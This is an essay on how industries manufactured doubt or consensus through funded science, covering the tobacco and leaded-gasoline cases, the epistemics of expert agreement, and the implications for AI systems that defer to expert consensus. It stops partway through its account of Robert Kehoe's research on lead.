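# Manufactured consensus and manufactured doubt in industry-funded science, and what they mean for AI that follows expert consensus

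## Why expert agreement counts as evidence, and when it does not

Companies have long paid for scientific research on their own products, and some have used the money to change what experts appear to believe. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. Tobacco companies paid scientists and physicians as advisers to undermine the evidence that tobacco is harmful, as the public-health scholar Tomori recalled in *Nature* in 2021. Manufactured consensus is professional agreement that an interested party has produced or propped up beyond what the evidence supports. Makers of opioid painkillers funded physicians and medical societies that taught doctors to regard addiction as a rare result of treatment.

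Manufactured consensus and manufactured doubt can each mislead people who settle a scientific question by asking what the experts think, as nearly everyone does on most questions. They can also mislead AI systems trained to answer in line with expert opinion. How much harm they do depends on how strong expert agreement was as evidence in the first place.

### Why novices count heads

A patient deciding whether to take a drug cannot rerun the trials and usually cannot follow an argument between specialists who interpret them differently. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) called this the novice/expert problem and listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals by people in the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

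Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. Only a specialist can say today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can check. Many health questions can't be checked this way, or can be checked only decades after people had to decide, so novices fall back on credentials and the number of experts on each side. Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that the examiners accept.

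A novice could instead try to settle the issue directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors rejected this approach because experts' training gives them a large advantage over everyone else. That reason is weaker for an AI system that can read the trial reports itself. But the system's users are still novices, and much of the case for having it defer is that they can't easily tell whether its departure from the experts is an insight or a mistake.

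### What independence is worth

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group of people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that each reaches an answer by a separate route, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that the majority is right then follows from the binomial distribution. If each expert is right 60% of the time, that chance is about 85% for 25 experts and about 98% for 101.

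Now suppose all 25 experts read a single review article and repeat its conclusion. The majority is then right exactly when the review is right. If the review's author is no more reliable than the other experts, that is 60% of the time, and the agreement of the other 24 adds no evidence.

The gap between independent and dependent experts is even wider when we already know how they divided. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, distinguishes this case from Condorcet's, which concerns a vote not yet taken, and discusses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's example of 50 people, each right 60% of the time, who split 30 to 20. The probability that the majority is correct is then more than 98%. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Each vote has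 a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, leaving ten, so even starting odds become 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58 to 1. Twenty-five independent experts who all agreed would give odds of about 25,000 to 1, while twenty-five who all repeated one review would give odds of 3 to 2, the same as a single expert.

Real experts fall somewhere between these extremes. They share teachers, journals and data without being copies of one another. A standard statistical formula converts a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent voices:

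effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. If each expert's estimate has variance σ², the average of n correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent ones has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts. With 25 experts and a correlation of 0.2, it is about 4.3. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. The formula applies strictly to averaged estimates and is only a rough guide for votes. A majority of five independent experts who are each right 60% of the time is correct about 68% of the time, and a majority of three about 65%. A majority of the correlated panel of 25 is therefore probably correct about two-thirds of the time, well short of the 85% for 25 independent experts.

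Studies of advice-taking reviewed in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* found that accuracy rises with the number of advisers, but each additional adviser helps less, to a degree that depends on how correlated the advisers are. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) discussed an algebraic result by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler on how much information one more correlated expert adds, and described the answer as "usually very little". But a correlated panel can still be useful. Jaksland calculated a lower limit on the reliability of the majority in such a panel and found that it exceeds the reliability of the average member, provided that the members are fairly competent and the dependence between them is moderate.

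### When a second opinion adds something

Correlation between experts is no defect if it arises only because they are all good at finding the truth. What reduces the value of a second opinion is agreement that would have occurred whether or not the claim was true. Goldman made this exact with a guru and his followers. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of their joint belief is the product of two parts:

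[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

A blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the bracket drops out. It also drops out if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false, because the ratio is still 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

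Goldman described two ways to meet that condition. Y may reach the conclusion without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and accept the conclusion only after answering them. The second way is important in practice because almost all scientists read other people's work in their field.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that agreement among experts can add evidence even when they depend on one another. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad copies her blindly, his answer gives an onlooker no further evidence. But if he checked her working, or had good reason to think she was good at logic, his agreement is new evidence. Suppose that Chad corrects half of Beth's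 mistakes and never changes a correct answer. He is then twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. If Beth is right 60% of the time, the answer they share is right 75% of the time.

Barnett accepts the verdict but gives a different reason why some opinions add no evidence. On this view, an opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known, which can happen even when nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines one person who sexes chickens by their head movements and millions who do it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies either one. If the lone judge says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider both equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with each other.

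An opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answer is uncertain in advance but useless to anyone who has seen Beth's. Goldman's ratio still works here, because Chad is equally likely to agree with Beth whether she is right or wrong. The ratio is a better test than predictability for judging sponsored expertise. If a company recruits advisers because they already hold a convenient view, or pays them to endorse one, they are about as likely to agree when the view is false as when it is true, so hiring 50 of them adds no more evidence than hiring one.

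Experts may still benefit from working together. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), objects that Goldman's emphasis on separate causal routes undervalues deliberation, and that large groups do well partly because members divide the work and rely on each other's results. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a similar fault in a purported proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Dellsén assumed that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Because dependent groups agree more often overall, this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If both groups are instead equally likely to agree on false hypotheses, the conclusion reverses. Wright still values autonomy, on less formal grounds, because people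 who think for themselves and know different things expose a hypothesis to more kinds of criticism, and conversation among them can help. On either account, it is most useful to know whether a panel's members tested the claim before agreeing with it.

### Shared evidence and shared interests

Experts can all think for themselves and still go wrong together if they work from the same material. Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), argued that in courtrooms and many expert panels, the truth normally affects people's judgments only through a shared body of evidence. A larger panel is therefore more likely to reach the conclusion the evidence favours, and if the evidence is misleading, a larger and more skilful panel is more likely to be wrong. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic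 advisers in 2007, before the financial crisis, who shared theoretical assumptions and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. Someone could therefore steer a profession without corrupting its members' reasoning, by controlling enough of what they read.

Agreement is weaker evidence when people rely on the same source, but how much weaker depends on the details. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) worked through a case of two friends who both predict a storm. The listener initially thinks a storm is 50% likely, and raises that to 68% after hearing the first friend. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the friends used different weather reports, but only to 76% if they used the same one. Even then, the second prediction adds a little, because it makes it more likely that the report really did forecast a storm. According to earlier experiments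 the paper cites, laypeople tend to miss this kind of redundancy, although they seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds better.

Some direct evidence also suggests that agreement can be a poor guide. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined panels of experts who had estimated quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. These panels were making estimates under uncertainty, so the finding is less relevant to a conclusion that many laboratories have tested over decades.

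Miller asks what best explains a community's agreement. One explanation is shared knowledge. The members may also have been lucky, may share a bias they are in no position to correct, or may have decided to present a united position for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, in 1956 leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and believed that the public coped badly with uncertainty.

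Miller names three conditions, each a matter of degree, under which knowledge becomes the best explanation:

- Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so that they really do agree on one thing.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
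- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

To show that the third condition is needed as well as the second, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies share no questionable assumption. Then it turns out that tobacco companies supported all of them. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement, even though the studies themselves have not changed.

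The example also shows that a sponsor with enough money can produce apparent consilience by funding several kinds of study. The diversity condition catches this only if someone can find out who paid, so it depends on provenance, the record of who funded, designed, wrote and published a piece of evidence and what that evidence relied on in turn. Experts with a mixture of motives can also agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and they resisted the correct view that bacteria did. Miller argues that the error persisted for several separate reasons: an influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist, a plausible theory that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies' lack of interest in a cure that would replace continual use of antacids with one course of antibiotics.

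A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias a researcher's judgment, whether or not it does. Having one does not imply dishonesty. The funding effect is a pattern across many studies in which sponsored studies favour their sponsor more often than independent studies do. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not be the cause, since companies might choose to study their more promising drugs. But until someone explains the difference, a favourable conclusion from a company-funded study is weaker evidence.

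Goldman noted that novices can often discover one expert's interests but find it much harder to see a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because the other experts they would ask for confirmation share it. In the formula for effective voices, a common sponsor raises ρ among all the experts it reaches.

### Consensus deference in AI systems

Consensus deference is a rule by which a person or an AI adopts the view that most relevant experts appear to hold, or treats it as the limit of reasonable opinion. One proposal for AI systems takes the second form, so that on a disputed question the system should present as reasonable only the views that relevant experts hold. This would stop it from giving a fringe claim equal standing with a well-tested one, and from presenting its own guesses as settled. But the rule works only if the apparent state of expert opinion is genuine. If a company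 has manufactured doubt, the system would present the company's position as one side of a legitimate debate, and if a company has manufactured consensus, the system would leave out the critics who were right. A system that follows the rule without examining how the experts came to agree is also, in Goldman's sense, a non-discriminating reflector, so its agreement gives no further evidence to a user who has already heard the experts' view.

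## Prolonging doubt about smoking

The tobacco industry's denial that smoking causes disease is the best-documented case of manufactured doubt. Leaks and lawsuits have made millions of company papers public, so anyone can compare what executives told smokers with what company scientists told the executives. The companies relied mostly on real scientists, real studies and, in the early years, a real disagreement, and made little use of fabricated data.

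### The Frank Statement

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and that an article in the American Medical Association's journal confirmed the link in 1950. In London that year, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In late 1953, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancer.

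That December the presidents of five cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America* (2007), written to defend a court ruling against the companies, describes the meeting. The firm immediately sought an understanding that no company would present its brand as less risky than the others. John Hill, who ran the firm, also persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

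On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. It ran in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, an account based on papers from a 1995 lawsuit. The text, which Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces, begins with the mouse experiments. The companies acknowledged that doctors "of professional standing" had conducted them, but said cancer researchers did not regard them as conclusive. According to the "distinguished authorities" the companies cited, lung cancer had many possible causes, the authorities did not agree on the cause, nobody had proved smoking was one, and the statistics could equally implicate many other aspects of modern life. The companies also promised to pay for research under a scientist of national repute and a board of advisers with no stake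 in tobacco.

Much of this was defensible in 1954. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies pointed out that the government's expert witness, the historian Allan Brandt, admitted under cross-examination that scientists with no industry ties disagreed about causation until 1964. One of them, Lewis Robbins, chief of cancer control at the US Public Health Service, concluded in 1961 that there was "no proof". The trial judge, Kessler (2006), also held in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus.

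The Frank Statement at first exaggerated doubt that already existed. It became manufactured doubt in the full sense as the evidence accumulated and the companies kept the same position for more than forty years.

### The research committee

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a distinguished geneticist who believed that cancer was largely hereditary. The companies had picked a scientist whose sincere views already suited them, so his scepticism was weak evidence about smoking. They hired Robert Hockett as his deputy, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

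According to the defence brief, the council spent more than $300 million between 1954 and 1999 on 1,335 grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. A board of outside scientists chose the projects. The grantees were free to publish whatever they found, and some of them reported links between smoking and disease. Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 Food and Drug Administration document cited council-funded research hundreds of times.

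Critics object mainly to the questions the council chose to fund. It paid for much sound work on heredity, viruses, immunity and the basic biology of cancer. The historian Robert Proctor has described this work as a distraction. A finding that some families are prone to cancer is no evidence that cigarettes are harmless, because a disease can have several causes. But a spokesman can truthfully cite it when talking about other causes. The companies replied that, by Brandt's own account, their research eventually covered every area of the relationship between smoking and disease, though with different emphases.

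The council paid a laboratory, Microbiological Associates, to expose mice to cigarette smoke. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris, complained in a memo that the programme seemed misdirected because its main mission appeared to be proving that smoking causes cancer. In 1980 the council's board declined to fund a third long-term study. At the trial, the government presented this as a retreat from an unwelcome result. The companies answered that nobody had shown that the board ever saw Osdene's memo, that the first study had produced no lung cancers, and that the council had funded the second to completion.

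In 1984 the council published the laboratory's final report word for word, with a two-paragraph foreword by its scientific director, Sheldon Sommers. One of the laboratory's scientists later swore that the foreword was "technically true" but "seriously misleading". Two years later, the laboratory's scientists wrote in a cancer journal that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs. The companies noted that this conclusion rested on a looser statistical threshold than the one planned. The council had also paid for the scientists' time to write that article. The dispute is about emphasis and about which study came next, and on this evidence it is hard to accuse the council of falsifying anything.

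Lawyers also influenced the research. From 1966 to 1990 the council administered "special projects", which the companies funded with lawsuits and regulation in mind. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how industry lawyers helped select research. These projects had a separate budget from the board's programme, and the companies maintained that they never compromised the board. But in 1978, when the council's lawyers advised against funding a study of nicotine and the nervous system, Sommers protested that the body should call itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The grant was approved two months later. The companies cited the episode as proof of the board's independence. It is some evidence of that, but it also shows that lawyers were reviewing proposals in the programme that was supposed to be free of them.

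From 1958 to 1999, the tobacco companies paid over $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, their joint lobbying and publicity body. That was about twice what the council spent on grants over a slightly longer period.

### What company scientists wrote

The companies' own scientists accepted much earlier that smoking causes disease. In 1956 scientists at R.J. Reynolds wrote that cigarette smoke contained "highly carcinogenic" chemicals and that manufacturers needed a way to remove them. By 1962 the company's scientists were calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". The research director at Philip Morris acknowledged in 1958 the growing evidence that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer. William Farone, who directed applied research there from 1977 to 1984, testified that no scientist at the company had ever told him that smoking does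 not cause disease.

In 1967, the Philip Morris general counsel publicly declared that nobody had found any ingredient in tobacco or smoke that causes human disease. The Tobacco Institute announced in a 1970 *Washington Post* advertisement that, after more than 20 years of research, the question about smoking and health was "still a question". As late as 1990, the industry maintained in a joint publication on children and smoking that science had not conclusively shown that cigarettes cause disease.

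The strategy takes its name from a Brown & Williamson proposal to put editorial text into cigarette advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* dates it to 1969, the usual date, while the Department of Justice gives 1967. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with what the public had already learned about smoking and disease. A senior Philip Morris executive had similarly said that contradictions in the science would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

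At trial the companies argued that these quotations left out context. The Brown & Williamson proposal also refers to an opportunity to put across "the real facts", and its author urged colleagues to stick to well-documented ones. The companies also argued that disagreeing with a consensus is not fraud, and that the private views of some employees don't show that the spokesmen were dishonest, since they may have believed what they were saying. This second argument has some force for individuals, because a press officer can easily be sincere and wrong, but it is much weaker for a company. If executives fund research on a question, learn the answer from their own laboratories and then tell the public that nobody knows it, using a spokesman who hadn't heard the answer does not excuse them.

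Someone can spread doubt using only well-documented facts. In selective reporting, they publicise the true results that favour one side and leave out the rest.

### Second-hand smoke

Evidence that smoke also harmed nonsmokers, who had not chosen the risk, gave governments a reason to ban smoking in workplaces. In 1978 the Roper polling firm warned the Tobacco Institute that this was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. The European Environment Agency has noted that the industry's strategies changed little when it turned to secondhand smoke, with lawyers and executives controlling the design, conduct and dissemination of the research.

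However, it became harder to see where the work came from. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how the companies recruited scientists in many countries as consultants on second-hand smoke. They also paid for research through a new body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. The broad name was useful to them because indoor air also contains dust, mould, solvents and cooking fumes, and a centre that studied all of these could make tobacco smoke look like a minor pollutant among many. Review articles by authors with industry ties were also much more likely than others to find passive smoking harmless.

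The companies' most ambitious target was an unpublished study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. It was the largest European investigation of lung cancer in non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke, and Philip Morris feared that it would lead to new restrictions across Europe. The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study* quotes a 1993 company memo whose first listed aim was to delay the study's progress or release. Ong and Glantz (2000), in *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study*, found in the company's files that Philip Morris planned to spend about $2 million on its response in a single year, as much as the study cost over ten years.

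When the results came out in 1998, they showed a 16% higher risk of lung cancer for people married to smokers, in line with earlier studies. Newspapers and the industry reported that the study had found no increase. This claim relied on a common misunderstanding, that a result shows no effect if it is not statistically significant. The result was not significant because the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk, 0.93 to 1.44, included 1, which means no effect. But on the scale that epidemiologists use for such ratios, the data were about as compatible with a 35% increase (1.16 × 1.16) as with none.

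The World Health Organization and IARC issued press releases calling the newspapers' interpretation "false and misleading", but the claim spread anyway. In Bangladesh, British American Tobacco sent the article to a newspaper that had been refusing cigarette advertisements.

Philip Morris also tried to change the rules by which scientists judge such studies. Between 1994 and 2000, seemingly independent seminars on "Good Epidemiology Practices" took place in several countries, often including other industries and topics. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) links the seminars to the campaign against the IARC study. One proposed standard would have set aside any relative risk of 2 or less as too weak to act on. Modest biases can produce small relative risks, so a careful epidemiologist could in good faith have endorsed caution about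 them. But a fixed rule would have dismissed the whole case against second-hand smoke, however many studies agreed.

The industry also targeted its critics. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that between 1988 and 1998 the industry, working through third parties, used advertising and lawsuits against Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, and tried to have Congress cut off his federal funding. Glantz co-wrote that account, and much of the research on the second-hand smoke campaign comes from his group, which has long opposed the industry. The company documents quoted in the account are public, so readers can check its claims.

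### Why it worked without faked results

The companies only had to keep the scientific argument going, not win it, and news reporting helped them. Reporters who cannot judge a technical dispute can protect themselves by quoting someone on each side, and the Tobacco Institute planned for this. According to its own guidance, the most valuable stories were those that cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease, under headlines such as "Controversy! Contradiction! Other factors! Unknowns!" *The Policy Dystopia Model* argues that uncritical coverage of tobacco "controversies" also does wider damage, because after enough of it some people conclude that a scientific study can support any position.

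Tobacco companies could easily find a dissenting scientist to quote. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts and the evidence is so strong that each has only a 1% chance of dissenting. About ten will still dissent, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 20,000. So when a company announces that eminent scientists disagree, its audience learns almost nothing. They would need to know the share of experts who dissent, which press releases tend to leave out.

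The companies also benefited from an unusually high standard of proof. Before 1964, many scientists believed that only experiments could establish a cause. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, so under this standard the question might stay open indefinitely, and Robbins did not expect to see it settled in his lifetime. He held that view sincerely, but it suited the companies very well, and they kept demanding experimental proof long after most of the field had stopped. A smoker deciding whether to quit, or a government deciding whether to print a warning, can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

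The scientists' apparent independence also helped prolong doubt. A professor at a respected university with a council grant looked independent of the companies, and in daily work usually was. But the companies chose which of these scientists the public heard. Philosophers have since built formal models of how such selection can mislead an audience even when every study is honest.

Historical records cannot show how much of the public's confusion the companies caused, since smokers had their own reasons to hope the evidence was wrong. Nason Maani and colleagues tested the effect of industry messages in an experiment published in 2022 as *Manufacturing doubt*. They randomly assigned people to read messages from either industry-sponsored or independent organisations about the harms of smoking, alcohol, sugary drinks or fossil fuels, then asked about the risks. Those who read the industry-sponsored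 messages were more likely to be unsure about the harm or confident of something false. Because the assignment was random, the messages probably caused the difference. The result doesn't translate directly into an effect on the public. A single reading in an online survey is much less exposure than decades of advertising, but people outside an experiment also hear warnings from doctors and friends.

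### Where it failed

The 1964 Surgeon General's report did the most to end the dispute among scientists. Its committee was hard to dismiss as partisan because health organisations and the Tobacco Institute could all strike names from the list of candidates, and nobody who had taken a public position on smoking could serve. The committee reviewed thousands of articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies later conceded at trial that the report's conclusions became the scientific consensus, although they argued that the committee had adopted a new view of causation, based on population studies instead of a demonstrated mechanism.

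The advice that a rule of deferring to expert consensus produces depends on the date. In 1960, an honest adviser who followed the rule would have told smokers that experts disagreed, which was true but not very helpful. From 1964, the same adviser would have told them that smoking causes lung cancer, provided the adviser relied on the committee's report rather than the balance of quotations in the newspapers. The industry publicly denied the link for decades after that. By its own account, the Tobacco Institute decided only in 1984 that its position lacked credibility with the public, and the companies did not begin deferring to the Surgeon General on causation until 1997.

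By then the tobacco companies' files were becoming public. Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, took confidential documents that later reached Congress. An anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" also sent them to Glantz. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes one of them, a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel assessed the coming Surgeon General's report and wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of papers on the leaked files, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Lawsuits by the states made many more documents public, and the 1998 settlement with the companies dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

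The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and included nearly 14,000 exhibits and live testimony from 84 witnesses. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. She wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" over more than 50 years, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld the ruling in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

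The penalties were modest by comparison. A higher court had already decided that the government could not use this law to take the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements, but years of appeals delayed these until 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

### Doubt as a service

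Other industries could hire people who knew the method. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a small group of prominent physicists through several disputes. Frederick Seitz, who had overseen a medical research programme for R.J. Reynolds, later disputed the evidence on global warming. Fred Singer attacked the US government's findings on second-hand smoke, as well as the science of ozone depletion and climate change. Both men had earned their scientific reputations mostly in other fields.

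Commercial firms offered a more routine version, which the epidemiologist David Michaels, later head of the US workplace safety agency, called "product defense" in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). The title adapts a phrase from the Brown & Williamson memo. When a study finds that workers exposed to a metal such as beryllium or chromium are falling ill, the manufacturers can hire a consultancy to obtain the raw data and reanalyse it. Grouping the workers differently or changing the cut-off for heavy exposure may weaken the association between exposure and illness. The consultants publish their version, and regulators then have two papers that draw opposite conclusions from the same records.

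Re-analysis is an ordinary and valuable part of science, and the second analysis is sometimes better, so it is difficult to object to any particular paper from a consultancy. The pattern is easier to see across a firm's whole output, if its re-analyses nearly always favour the client and it rarely re-analyses the client's own studies.

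## Controlling the research on leaded gasoline

The cigarette companies spent decades disputing research from laboratories they did not control, but the companies that put lead into gasoline had less to dispute because they paid for most of the research themselves. The physician Herbert Needleman wrote in *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (2000) that experts generally agreed between 1926 and 1965 that lead was toxic only at high exposures and that lead in the air was harmless. Most of their data came from the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which the makers of leaded gasoline financed.

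### Sold first, tested later

On December 9, 1921, General Motors researchers in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful engines practical. Other additives also worked. In *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, Kovarik (2005) cites company papers in which the same researchers discussed alcohol and benzene blends, and argues that lead was adopted because it was cheap and very profitable. Yet in 1925 the companies told officials that there was no substitute, which would have made a ban look more costly.

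In October 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that the lead additive in gasoline could be a serious menace. A division director there opposed a government study because it might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont, a partner in the venture, about the health effects, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had seriously considered them, though "no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

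General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces how the terms changed. In September 1923 the Bureau agreed not to issue progress reports to the press. By June 1924 it also had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment and criticism. Two months later Ethyl, the corporation set up to sell the additive, had the word "approval" added, which gave it a veto over government research. A General Motors research director had already told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger.

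In the last week of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey, and 35 of the other 44 suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. For all the plants making the additive, Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, gives 13 to 15 known deaths, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its finding that the danger to the public from lead in the streets was remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading authority on lead, objected that the Bureau's experimenters had kept the test animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

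Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, helped defend the report. In an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health*, he wrote of "complete safety" as far as the public was concerned. The journal printed it unsigned, so readers would have taken it for the judgment of their profession and had no way of knowing that the writer was a consultant to Ethyl.

### The 1925 conference

The Surgeon General convened industry, labour and public health experts in Washington on May 20, 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, spoke for the industry. He promised that the company would stop distributing the product immediately if anyone could show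 an actual hazard, but argued that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion".

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on the historian Alan Loeb to explain why this offer suited Ethyl so well. Sales would continue if leaded gasoline was harmless, and if it was harmful, they would continue until someone proved it, which would take a long time and leave the public bearing the risk. A New York hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the product stay off the market until someone conclusively showed it was not poisonous.

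Most of the public health officials present preferred Kehoe's rule, partly because nobody can prove that a substance is perfectly safe, and a government that insisted on such proof would approve very little. The president of the American Public Health Association said that nothing in big-city health statistics would justify a ban. But requiring critics to show harm is reasonable only if people without a stake in the answer have the money to look for that harm.

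Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline, 57 who did similar work without it, and 61 from factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. In January 1926, after seven months, it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

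The study was too short to detect slow damage and included only working men, so it could rule out only rapid, obvious poisoning among them. The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged Congress to fund continued research under the Surgeon General, but that research never happened. Kehoe wrote that, with no evidence of immediate danger, "the industry most concerned" should pay for further studies. Sales resumed in 1926, and many reports of the committee's findings presented leaded gasoline as safe.

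### Kehoe's argument

General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl supported the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe directed the laboratory and was also Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him a dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary. Kehoe praised the laboratory to the university's president as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead.

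His case for leaded gasoline had four steps:

1. Lead occurs naturally in soil, food and water, so people have always had it in their bodies.
2. The body excretes about as much lead as it takes in.
3. Lead causes illness only above a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL).
4. The public is well below that threshold, so anyone who wants restrictions must first show harm.

Kehoe (1960), in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, called the presence of lead in human tissue inevitable. That was true of traces, but his argument also depended on the amounts found in modern Americans being natural, which only a comparison with unexposed people could show. His first comparison group was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same buildings as people who did. After critics objected, he travelled to a village outside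 Mexico City and found lead in the residents too, but they cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had measured the lead in the dishes but did not think it mattered much.

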